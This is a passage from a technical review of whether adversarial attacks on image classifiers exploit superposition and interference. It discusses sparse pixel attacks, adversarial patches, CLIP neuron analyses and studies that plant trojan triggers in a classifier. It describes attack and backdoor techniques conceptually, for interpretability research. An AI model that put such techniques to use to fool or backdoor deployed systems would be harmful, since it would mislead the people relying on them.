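where $H$ is the entropy of the shares. Four entries with equal shares count as 4 features. If one entry has 70% of the total and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means that the network represents more effective features than it has neurons.

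How adversarial training changed this number depended on the task and the size of the network:

- With two classes to tell apart, on MNIST or on a similar collection of clothing pictures, the count rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes it fell by up to 60%.
- With three classes, mild adversarial training often raised the count and stronger training lowered it.
- Networks with a single layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task. Those with 512 neurons gained them, even with ten classes.
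- In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features, while the count in the last two stages grew up to fourfold. In a version a quarter as wide, the growth in the late layers disappeared.

The ResNet-18 result and Gorton and Lewis's result could both be correct, though they seem to contradict each other. Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18, but their networks had to learn the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10. A harder task should lower the count, according to the pattern Bereska and colleagues found.

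I would be careful about treating either as a measurement of interference. Entropy depends on how evenly a network uses its features, not on the angles between them. A layer of 512 neurons could go from 100 to 300 effective features and still have room for all of them at right angles. When Bereska and colleagues made the autoencoder's penalty on active entries too weak, larger dictionaries kept splitting the same features into more pieces, which kept raising the count. They recommend comparing networks only under identical settings and not reading $F$ as a literal number of features.

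### Interference weights and clean neurons

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, gives the clearest reason to expect networks to mix unrelated concepts. If features share a space, the connections between them cannot be independent either. The note returns to the toy network that copies a list of features through a narrow layer, here with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The effective weight from feature $i$ to output $j$ is $w_i \cdot w_j$. A network that copied perfectly would have a weight of 1 from each feature to its own output and 0 to every other output. In the narrow network, many of the weights to other outputs are not zero, and Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. They do not help the network on ordinary data and may make it slightly worse, but they are real connections, and the note mentions the hypothesis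 that they are one cause of adversarial perturbations.

Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one did not predict those in the other. The class overlaps in the CIFAR-10 transformers agreed between runs, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, so by this test they look more like something the networks learned. The test is not decisive, because strongly structured data also made the overlaps agree in Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence.

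Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, holds the opposite view, partly because of results from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had been able to interpret almost no neurons in the original network's last layer. After retraining it with newer architectural improvements, but at the same size and on the same data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. This challenges the account based on toy networks, in which networks combine unrelated features because they have too few neurons to represent them separately.

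Most of the other recent evidence concerns language models. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately, and that about another 7% have two related functions. These estimates depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself", which looks like an arbitrary mixture to anyone who has not watched it develop. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found independently, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

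In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the Gospels, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that changing a single fact usually requires altering many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

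### Would clean neurons rule out interference?

Attacks would follow shared directions in some layers. But if every feature in a layer has its own neuron, the features do not share directions, because the neurons in a layer are at right angles by construction. If Cammarata's findings hold for image classifiers in general, this would remove one of the main reasons to expect interference in such layers.

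But superposition, where a layer has more features than dimensions, is not the only reason a neuron may respond to several concepts. *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) gives several others. For example, two features at right angles may both lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. Showing that superposition was the wrong explanation for some confusing neurons therefore does not show that superposition is absent.

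Transformer neurons can also interfere with each other through the residual stream, even if each neuron represents only one feature. The residual stream is a running total that all later layers read, and each neuron adds one fixed vector to it, multiplied by the neuron's activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The CIFAR-10 transformers of Stevinson and colleagues have 12 layers with 1,536 such neurons each, so 18,432 vectors share a stream of 384 dimensions. At most 384 of them can be at right angles to each other, so others must overlap. A later neuron that detects pointed ears will therefore also respond slightly to other features whose vectors overlap with the direction for pointed ears.

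The evidence for clean neurons also comes mostly from strong activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the specialised blocks of a language model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This is a good reason to ignore weak activations when explaining ordinary behaviour, but not when explaining a dense attack, which may work by adding up thousands of small effects that normally cancel out.

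It is also unclear whether the sparsity is as simple as one model suggests. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. Within each of the four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, the unit of text they process. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, says that much of the motivation for interpretability comes from unexpected behaviour in new situations. Adversarial images are such a situation, and neurons that look clean on typical inputs may behave differently on them.

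Clean neurons could make interference much easier to test, because researchers would have the features and their directions without a separate autoencoder. For an attack that changes the classifier's prediction from "dog" to "cat", they could work out how much of the change in the scores came through neurons for cat-like features and how much through neurons for unrelated ones. They could then restore each group of neurons to its original activations and see whether the attack still worked. The same procedure would work for a sparse attack on five pixels.

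## Which pixels do sparse attacks choose, and what have researchers read into them?

The simplest way to interpret a sparse attack on a photograph is to look at where the changed pixels fall. They often lie on or near something meaningful, such as an animal's head. Most published interpretations come from inspecting a few pictures by eye, though some researchers have also traced the effects of the changes through the network's layers.

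### Heads, wings and antlers

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, inspected the pixels that their attack changed in ImageNet photographs of animals. The changes tended to gather around the head, but not consistently on any one part, such as the eyes or ears, and in many pictures they also spread to other areas. The researchers also compared three networks, using pictures of a chihuahua and an ostrich as examples. On all three, the changes lay around areas that look important to a person but clustered differently on each network.

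On CIFAR-10, some changes seemed to resemble the wrong class. When the network's prediction changed from "bird" to "plane", the changed pixels looked like wings, a tail or a nose. When the wrong prediction was "deer", they were mostly around the head and looked like antlers. Modas and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or whether people who did not know the wrong class saw the same shapes. Someone who has read the word "deer" can easily see antlers in a few pixels of a 32 × 32 image. In a later thesis, Modas calls the link between the changed pixels and the image's content qualitative.

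The researchers also used 4,000 ImageNet pictures to test whether perturbations made for one network fool another. They took the modest success rates as a sign that the networks share some semantic information. A control elsewhere in the paper makes this doubtful. When the researchers set randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, changing about as many as SparseFool typically did, they also fooled the networks fairly often.

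| Attacked network | Perturbations made for the other two networks | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 25.3% (from ResNet-101), 28.2% (from DenseNet-161) | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 10.8% (from VGG-16), 17.5% (from DenseNet-161) | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 8.2% (from VGG-16), 12.1% (from ResNet-101) | 14.5% |

Three of the six transfers did better than random changes and three did worse. The comparison is inexact because the random changes always used extreme values, and their number matched what SparseFool needed on the attacked network, not on the network the perturbation came from. Low transfer doesn't prove that the networks use different features. SparseFool stops as soon as the first network errs, so a slightly different decision boundary can be enough to make the perturbation fail on the second. Lin and colleagues report much better transfer for their own sparse attack, for example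 63.3% from VGG-19 to ResNet-101.

All of this is evidence that the networks' outputs are sensitive to the chosen pixels. Nobody recorded the networks' internal activations, so it remains a guess that pixels resembling antlers moved those activations along a direction that represents antlers.

### Following one pixel through the layers

In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (2019), Vargas and Su, who helped develop the attack, recorded a ResNet's activations on a CIFAR-10 image before and after the attack and subtracted one set from the other. Each convolutional layer applies many filters at every position in the image, so they reduced the differences at each position to one number, either the largest or the average across the filters. They plotted the results for each layer as a "propagation map".

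In a successful attack, the difference starts as a small spot and spreads until it strongly affects more than a quarter of the last map. Some spreading is expected, because each position in a deeper layer depends on a larger area of the image. But unsuccessful changes can spread just as strongly. One lowered the network's confidence in the correct answer "horse" from 99% to 52%. Another, on a picture of an airplane, spread in a similar way but lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%.

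Of 1,000 attacks, 318 succeeded and 682 failed. The average maps for the two groups looked similar, except that failed attacks tended to lie further from the centre of the image and spread more evenly.

A likely reason is that a propagation map shows how much the activations change at each position but not which filters change, so it discards the direction of the shift. Suppose a layer has two filters and the margin is the first activation minus the second. Lowering both activations by 3 does not change the margin, while lowering only the first reduces it by 3. A map of the largest difference would show 3 in both cases. In the averaged maps, which Vargas and Su used to compare the two groups, a rise in one filter can also cancel a fall in another, because the published formula keeps the sign of each difference.

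The study therefore traces activations without establishing a direction, although the recorded activations would have made that possible. One could keep the difference for each filter and compare the full list of differences with a known direction, as Stevinson and colleagues did at the last layer for dense attacks.

Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact choice of pixel matters. For each of 1,638 successful attacks on ResNet, they applied the same colour change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels. The network still gave a wrong answer in 31.3% of cases, compared with 3.1% when they moved the change to a random position. The rates for LeNet, a much smaller and older network, were similar, at 33.1% and 4.9% across 2,934 attacks. They conclude that the network's weak points are the small areas its filters cover rather than individual pixels. The results only partly support this, because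 moving the change by one pixel made the attack fail in about two thirds of cases.

### Suppressing the old class and promoting the new one

An attack can reduce the margin by lowering the score of the correct class or by raising the score of a wrong one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured how much each part of a perturbation contributed to these two effects. They divided each picture into squares of 13 × 13 pixels and undid the changes in one square at a time, leaving the rest of the perturbation in place. For square $i$, $d_{0,i}$ is the amount by which the correct class's score then rises, and $d_{t,i}$ is the amount by which the target's score falls. Their ratio gives

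$$r_i = \log_2 \frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}.$$

For example, if undoing the changes in one square raises the score for "badger" by 0.5 and lowers the score for "computer" by 2, then $r_i$ is 2. Xu and colleagues say that a square mainly promotes the target if $r_i$ is above 1, mainly suppresses the correct class if $r_i$ is below −1, and does both if $r_i$ is in between.

The study covered 5,000 ImageNet pictures, two networks and four attacks. Most of these attacks were far from sparse. Even the sparsest, the attack on groups of pixels from *Structured Adversarial Attack*, changed about 30,800 colour values per picture on ResNet, or 11% of the total.

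The balance between the two effects varied with the picture. In an attack that changed "badger" to "computer", most squares mainly promoted "computer". In a picture that contained both a hamster and a cup, the attack suppressed the hamster and promoted the cup. In an attack that changed "bald eagle" to "hen", changes to the same area of the bird both suppressed "bald eagle" and promoted "hen".

Xu and colleagues compared these squares with class activation maps, which are heat maps of the areas that support a given class. Their interpretability score is the L2 size of the changes within the hottest 30% of the map, divided by the L2 size of the whole perturbation. The structured attack scored highest, but the scores need to be compared with a baseline of $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, which a perturbation spread evenly over the picture would score.

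They also found that squares with stronger changes had larger effects on the scores, and that this correlation was strongest for the structured attack. Part of the correlation is automatic, because a sparse attack leaves many squares unchanged, and unchanged squares have no effect on the scores.

Xu and colleagues learned more by rerunning the attacks with parts of the picture off limits. They excluded the squares with the smallest effects, which together accounted for 30% of the total. The structured attack on ResNet still succeeded on every picture. It changed 18,744 values instead of 30,823, and the perturbation's L2 norm was slightly smaller, so about two fifths of the values it had originally changed were unnecessary.

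In another test, they restricted an attack from "flatworm" to "knot" to the area that most supported "flatworm". The attack then needed much larger changes, with the maximum L2 size in any square rising from 0.25 to 1.2. They attribute this to the attack losing access to the places where it could best promote "knot". This is a good test of the distinction, but they show it for only one picture.

Xu and colleagues switched to projected gradient descent, a dense attack, to look inside a network. They used pictures in which people had labelled objects, colours and textures, and matched these labels to the filters of a ResNet-152. In an attack from "airliner" to "seashore", late filters for airplanes responded less and filters for beaches responded more. An early filter for blue responded both before and after the attack, which they attribute to sky and sea both being blue.

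The filter for blue comes closer than anything else in these studies to a representation shared by two classes. It isn't evidence of interference, which would make the filter respond to something that is not blue. The sky in the picture is blue, and the network can use that as evidence for either class.

Xu and colleagues also switched off ten filters that were sensitive to the attack and easy to label. On 1,000 test pictures, this raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 41.7% to 60.1%, while switching off ten random filters lowered it to 40.5%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 78.2% to 75.9%. This suggests that the attack worked partly through those filters. It supports a claim about direction, but only for a dense attack.

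### Obscuring and leading noise

Lin and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2025, using an attack that changes only a few dozen colour values in a typical ImageNet picture. They call changes that cover identifying features of the true object "obscuring noise" and changes that add features of the wrong class "leading noise". In their main example, VGG-16 relabels a candle as "toilet tissue". They describe the changes on the wick as obscuring noise and those within a shape like toilet tissue as leading noise. Their only other example is a canoe that ResNet-50 relabels as "wing".

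Two pictures are very little evidence for a general account of how attacks work, and Lin and colleagues' check is circular. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas contributing to a chosen class score. The map for "candle" on the original picture highlighted the wick, and the map for "toilet tissue" on the attacked picture highlighted the area with the leading noise. But the attack had changed pixels to raise this network's score for "toilet tissue", so a Grad-CAM map of the same network for that score is likely to highlight those changes even if they look nothing like toilet tissue.

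The two maps are also for different classes, so they could differ even without the attack. The map for "toilet tissue" on the original photograph might already highlight the same area. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their examples by plotting maps for both classes before and after the attack.

Xu and colleagues' procedure would also be a better test of the two kinds of noise. If the labels are right, undoing only the leading noise should lower the score for "toilet tissue" and barely affect the score for "candle". Undoing only the obscuring noise should mainly raise the score for "candle".

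The attack's rules also limit where noise can appear. To keep every colour value $x$ between 0 and 1, Lin and colleagues let it change by at most the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. A value of 0.5 can move to 0 or 1, but a value of 0.95 can move by only 0.05, and a value of 0 or 1 cannot move. The attack is therefore unlikely to put much noise on a bright flame or a black background, even if the network relies heavily on them.

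### When an attack favours whole regions

Scattered pixels rarely form a recognisable shape, so several researchers have designed attacks that change pixels in groups. *Structured Adversarial Attack* penalises the sum of the L2 norms of each group's changes, which pushes the changes in many groups to zero. In its opening example, a network relabels a picture of an ostrich as "unicycle". A dense attack altered almost every square of the picture, while the structured attack altered only some, in a pattern that the researchers compare to the frame of a unicycle.

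If the groups are separate squares on a fixed grid, changing two neighbouring squares costs as much as changing two distant ones. Overlapping groups make neighbours cheaper. ATOS, the attack developed by Heshmati and colleagues, slides a window across the picture and treats the pixels at each position of the window as a group. With $\delta_i$ for the change to colour value $i$, its penalty is

$$\sum_{\text{windows } b} \left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i \in b} \delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right).$$

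A window without changes adds 0 to this sum, and a window with a change much larger than $\sigma$ adds nearly 1. The attack gradually reduces $\sigma$, so the penalty approaches the number of windows that contain a change.

On CIFAR-10, the window covers 4 × 4 pixels and moves one pixel at a time, so a pixel away from the edge lies in 16 windows. Changing an adjacent pixel as well adds only 4 more windows, because the two pixels share 12, while changing a distant one adds 16. A solid block of 16 pixels touches 49 windows, and 16 widely scattered pixels touch 256. The attack can still produce separate patches, but only if their effect on the network outweighs the added penalty.

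The window also limits how much detail the result can reveal. On ImageNet the window covers 16 × 16 pixels and moves two pixels at a time, so the four pixels of each 2 × 2 block lie in the same windows. Once $\sigma$ is small, the penalty for changing all four is about the same as for changing one.

Heshmati and colleagues compared the grouped version of ATOS with a version that treats each pixel separately and with GSE (Group-wise Sparse and Explainable adversarial attacks), an earlier attack that also favours regions. The table shows how many pixels each method changed in untargeted attacks.

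| Network | ATOS, separate pixels | ATOS, overlapping groups | GSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 6 | 15 | 29 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 98 | 666 | 558 |
| ViT-S/16 (ImageNet) | 211 | 860 | 374 |

With overlapping groups, ATOS changed between 2.5 and 7 times as many pixels as it did without them, so most of the pixels in these regions result from the grouping rule and were not needed to fool the network. On the vision transformer ViT-S/16, GSE changed fewer than half as many pixels as the grouped version of ATOS, but its changes were more spread out, touching 1,107 overlapping blocks of 8 × 8 pixels compared with 860. Someone looking for a recognisable shape could therefore reach different conclusions about the same network depending on the attack.

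One pattern in the chosen pixels probably does come from the network. ViT-S/16 cuts each picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels before processing it. Heshmati and colleagues point out that, in a picture of a chickadee that the network relabels as "vacuum", the changed pixels follow these patches even when the attack does not group neighbouring pixels. The chosen pixels can reflect how a network is built, as well as any concepts it has learned.

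### What changes after adversarial training?

Adversarial training against dense attacks makes sparse attacks somewhat harder. Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a limited L-infinity size. SparseFool then had to change a median of 2.44% of the pixels (about 25) instead of 1.27% (about 13), but it still fooled the network on every picture.

In the later thesis, Modas takes this as a sign that sparse and dense attacks exploit different image features. That may be true, but the size of the changes is a simpler explanation. The training attacks changed each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas a sparse attack can move a value across the whole scale. A network could remain vulnerable to such large changes even if both kinds of attack used the same features.

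Lin and colleagues report a larger effect. Their attack fooled ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers every time. On adversarially trained classifiers, its success rate was 72.1% for ImageNet and either 62.5% or 66.4% for CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. They do not examine whether obscuring and leading noise look different on these networks.

When Heshmati and colleagues looked at the changes made to pictures on ordinary networks, the changes lay only partly on the object and often meant nothing to a person. They then attacked two of the most robust ImageNet classifiers available, using the grouped version of ATOS with an additional penalty on large changes. In the two randomly chosen pictures they show, the changed regions seemed to contain parts of the wrong class. When both networks relabelled the same picture as "snail", the changed regions differed. The method from *Structured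 Adversarial Attack* also fooled these networks, but its changes did not always look meaningful, so the choice of attack matters as well as the network's training.

Heshmati and colleagues describe their results as counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change in a picture for the network to classify it differently. This is a reasonable use for them, but it weakens any case for interference. If a network outputs "snail" only after something like a snail has appeared in the picture, it is responding to direct evidence. Such a change may not even count as an adversarial perturbation, because "snail" could now be correct.

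### Which pixels might reveal a shared direction?

None of these studies shows that two unrelated concepts share a direction, and their most memorable examples seem to have more ordinary explanations. Pixels shaped like antlers would be direct evidence for "deer", and noise on a wick removes such evidence for "candle". In the pentagon network, by contrast, the minimal perturbation changed an input that belongs to neither the correct class nor the target class.

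In a photograph, the best candidates for interference are therefore the changed pixels that neither cover the original object nor resemble the wrong class. Modas and colleagues saw changes spread over other parts of many pictures, and Heshmati and colleagues found many changes outside the object. Neither group tested these pixels separately.

One could undo all the other changes and measure how much these pixels still reduce the margin. If they have a clear effect, one could then record which filters they activate and check whether those filters normally respond to something unrelated. Even a positive result could reflect a spurious correlation, for example if the deer in the training pictures often stood on grass.

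## What is gained by changing a few concepts or internal features instead of pixels?

A concept such as "contains a traffic light" means the same thing in every picture, so researchers can test a claim about traffic lights on new pictures. What a pixel represents depends on the picture, since a bright red pixel may belong to a stop sign in one photograph and a tomato in another. Even a minimal perturbation of three pixels therefore supports conclusions about only one picture.

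*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes a method that closely resembles a sparse attack but corrects errors instead of causing them. It starts from an input that a network misclassifies and varies the amounts of named concepts until the network classifies it correctly. It is designed to change as few concepts as possible, and it cannot add a concept that the picture already contains. The L0 size here is the number of concepts changed, each of which may correspond to thousands of pixels.

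The drawback is that someone has to name the concepts. If the names don't match what the network represents, a short list of concepts can mislead more than a list of pixels, because it looks like an explanation.

### Describing a neuron in words

CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. To classify a picture as a ship or a truck, CLIP compares the picture's position in that space with those of "A photo of a ship" and "A photo of a truck". Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used this shared space to describe neurons in words.

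They first had to measure what a neuron does. Its direct contribution to the output is negligible, and removing it reveals little because other neurons make up for the loss. They therefore calculated the part of its effect that passes through the later attention heads, which are components that move information between different parts of the image. For neuron $n$ and picture $I$, this effect is roughly

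$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n.$$

The direction $r_n$ is the same for every picture, $x_n(I)$ is the strength of the effect on picture $I$, and $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all the neurons in a layer with this approximation, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. But in one layer they measured, a single direction accounted for only about 48% of the variance in a neuron's effects.

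They then wrote each direction as a sum of word directions,

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_{nj}\, t_j,$$

where $t_j$ is the position of word $j$ in the shared space and most of the coefficients $\gamma_{nj}$ are zero. A greedy algorithm chooses the words from a list of the 30,000 most common ones in English. It took 128 words per neuron to bring CLIP close to its original accuracy, so the four words that the paper prints for each neuron are a small part of the description.

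For neuron 2914, those four words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The pictures on which it has the largest effect include cars and boats, and Gandelsman and colleagues use it to illustrate that neurons often combine unrelated concepts. But yachts, motorhomes and convertibles are all expensive vehicles, and Cirrus is also the name of a maker of small private aircraft. When longer descriptions replace the single words, the top results include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The neuron may simply represent luxury, although the neck folds are harder to explain. A list of words can't settle whether it represents one concept or several.

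### Making pictures that should cause an error

A neuron that links two concepts should cause a particular kind of mistake. For example, if a neuron in CLIP responds to elephants but also pushes the output towards "dog", adding an elephant to a picture of a cat should make CLIP more likely to answer "dog".

To find such cases, Gandelsman and colleagues take the direction $v$ from the correct class to the wrong one in the shared space. They select the 100 neurons whose directions align most closely with $v$, in either sense, and give each word $j$ the score

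$$\sum_n \gamma_{nj}\,(v \cdot r_n).$$

In a made-up example, one neuron pushes towards "dog" with $v \cdot r_n = 0.4$ and has a coefficient of 0.5 for "elephant", so it adds $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ to the score for "elephant". Another neuron pushes away from "dog", with $v \cdot r_n = -0.3$, and has a coefficient of −0.2 for "elephant". It adds 0.06, because an elephant weakens its push away from "dog".

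Gandelsman and colleagues filtered out synonyms of the wrong class and gave the 25 highest-scoring words that remained to a language model. The model wrote short descriptions of pictures that contain the correct class and as many of these words as possible, and an image generator drew them. The researchers then removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong class or did not show the correct one.

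The results were compared with three baselines. One took its words from 100 random neurons, another measured each neuron's effect by removing the neuron, and the last ignored neurons and used the words closest to $v$. The table gives the number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two classes, averaged over three runs.

| Correct class and predicted error | Words from selected neurons | Random neurons | Effects measured by removal | Words closest to $v$ |
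|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, mistaken for automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Dog, mistaken for deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird, mistaken for frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Ship, mistaken for truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship, mistaken for automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Words from the selected neurons fooled CLIP on an average of 9.7 out of 100 pictures across the five tasks. Words from random neurons fooled it on only 0.6, so clutter alone can't explain the errors. The words closest to $v$ fooled it on 2.1, which suggests that the neurons carry information that the words' positions in the shared space do not. The advantage is less clear for birds mistaken for frogs, where the gap between 8.0 and 5.0 is smaller than the variation between runs.

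Most of the pictures failed to fool CLIP, even in the best case. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that other neurons may counteract the ones they selected, and that the image generator sometimes leaves out parts of the description. They also show heat maps in which the added objects contribute most to the wrong answer. A more direct test would cancel the selected neurons' effects on the successful pictures and check whether CLIP then gets them right.

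### Why the order of the steps matters

When researchers interpret an attack afterwards, as with the pixels that looked like antlers, it is hard to say what pattern would have counted against their explanation.

In the CLIP study, the network's weights determined the words before any of the pictures existed, so the prediction could have failed. The baselines show how often it would have come true for other reasons. For ships mistaken for trucks, the baselines produced no errors. The two-feature attack on MNIST also began with a prediction, but it has no success rate to compare.

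A successful prediction does not explain why the neuron responds to both concepts. The cause could again be a spurious correlation, for example if deer often stand in forests in the training pictures. A case for interference would require showing that the added concept and the wrong class are not correlated in the training data. The synonym filter does not establish this.

Smaller units may help, but each one may still respond to more than one concept. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) pairs each neuron in the last layer of another version of CLIP with individual attention heads. Some pairs seemed to combine fewer concepts, but others still responded to several.

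### Adversarial patches that people can describe

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used the attack itself to suggest the concept. They argue that perturbing individual pixels rarely teaches people anything general about a network. Their attack instead alters the internal activations of an image generator, which then produces a patch covering a sixteenth of the picture, or about 3,100 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. The attack is therefore sparse only in the sense that it adds one object.

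Because the patch must work on many pictures of the same class, in random positions and despite blurring and rotation, it can't depend on the details of one photograph. When Casper and colleagues trained patches to make a network classify bees as flies, the generator produced colourful balls. They guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect and pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network's prediction changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

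This "copy/paste" test matters because a generated patch could work through a pattern that people overlook instead of through the coloured balls they notice. A photograph of a real traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern. However, the researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural objects for most of the attacks, and for each attack they show the six pictures out of 50 on which it worked best. They call their evaluation a proof of concept.

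*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a program that finds copy/paste attacks without relying on a human to guess them. The program generates ten adversarial patches, then searches about 265,000 natural images for those whose activations near the end of the network are most similar to the patches' activations. It discards any image that the network associates with the target class and keeps the ten that work best. The program found successful patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of from earlier work.

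They then attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, targeting the five classes the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches, which looked unrelated to the target, 6.9% caused the intended error at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the target class. The method mostly failed between dissimilar classes. Only one of 1,000 patches reliably made the network mistake clothing for something found in traffic.

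Some of these errors probably come from the training data. A cat makes the network label an envelope as a carton, which Casper and colleagues attribute to a bias in the dataset. They attribute other errors to the network's representations. For example, black and white birds make it predict "killer whale". But killer whales are also black and white, so the network may be responding to a property they share with the birds. Most attacks worked only between similar classes, which also suggests that the network responds to shared properties.

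A stricter test requires knowing the right answer in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 "trojans" in an image classifier, each linking a particular trigger to a wrong class. For example, they relabelled training pictures containing a fork as "cicada". They then used nine methods to generate pictures of what might trigger each error, and asked 1,000 people to pick the true trigger from eight options.

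Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The patches from image generators and the automated copy/paste method were among the most helpful, but people averaged no more than 50% correct with any method. Every method failed on triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. Pictures made to excite individual inner neurons helped less than pictures made to excite the output for the wrong class, probably because a network recognises a trigger through many neurons at once.

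This is good evidence that readable attacks can help people find a hidden association. It is not evidence about interference, because a trojan is a correlation the researchers put into the training data. A method could find all 12 trojans and still be unable to show whether two unrelated concepts share a direction.

### Do the same overlaps recur in different language models?

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that many overlaps between unrelated features recur across networks. If features overlapped only because a network runs out of room, one might expect the overlaps to differ from one network to the next, as the interference weights do in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues. Gong, Lai and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare features in two small language models and looked for pairs that overlapped strongly in both but had unrelated descriptions.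 Some effects of these overlaps also carried over to larger models, though unevenly across types of feature.

Two language models judged the shared pairs and found a plausible indirect connection in only 27.7% of them. The remaining pairs may be accidents of storage that similar training data repeatedly produce, or they may reflect associations that both models missed. In a separate comparison of strongly and weakly overlapping pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar, a language model judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more related 64.3% of the time, so at least some of these overlaps seem meaningful.

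The features are also uncertain. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes to a text can greatly alter a sparse autoencoder's readings, even when the language model's activations keep much the same meaning.

### Tracing shared representations by training on one mistake

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) teach a language model one mistake and measure which of its other answers change, without using dictionaries or directions. For example, they train it to fill the gap in "A ___ quacks" with the made-up word "glam" instead of "duck". If the model represents duck the bird separately from duck the food, the mistake should spread more to other sentences about the bird than to sentences about the food. The training sentence is a deliberately wrong lesson rather than a perturbed input,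 though Rozner and Shain call it an adversarial example.

They measure the spread by the change in the odds of the wrong word against the right one. Suppose the lesson raises the probability of "glam" in some other sentence from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers that of "duck" from 0.8 to 0.4. The odds of "glam" against "duck" rise by a factor of 20, and the measure is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.

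The method makes no assumption about how the model arranges its activations, but it does measure an overlap of a kind. After one small step of ordinary gradient descent on lesson $a$, with step size $\eta$, any score $s_b$ for another sentence changes by about

$$\Delta s_b \approx -\eta\; \nabla L_a \cdot \nabla s_b,$$

where $L_a$ is the training loss for the lesson and both gradients are taken over all the model's weights. A lesson spreads to sentences that depend on the same weights in a similar way. Nobody has to decide beforehand which layer to examine or what a feature looks like.

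In one experiment, Rozner and Shain used the ending "-er", which means something different in "teacher" and "taller". They scored how reliably what a model learned spread more among words with the same sense of "-er" than between the two senses, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Five trained models scored between 0.74 and 0.89, while the same models with random weights scored between 0.51 and 0.54. For different senses of the same word, the ranges were 0.69 to 0.87 with training and 0.50 to 0.56 without.

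This control matters because some methods find structure where none should exist. Rozner and Shain point to distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that has a desired effect on the output and can succeed even in a model with random weights. Their own method also picks up some superficial similarity, since what an untrained model learned about one word still carried over to words that shared a token with it. After training, this effect almost disappeared between the two groups of "-er" words.

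A simple comparison of activations separated the "-er" groups slightly better than the new method did, at least when Rozner and Shain picked the best layer for the comparison afterwards. Training on a mistake has the advantage of showing an effect on behaviour, but it does not show where the shared representation is or how to change it.

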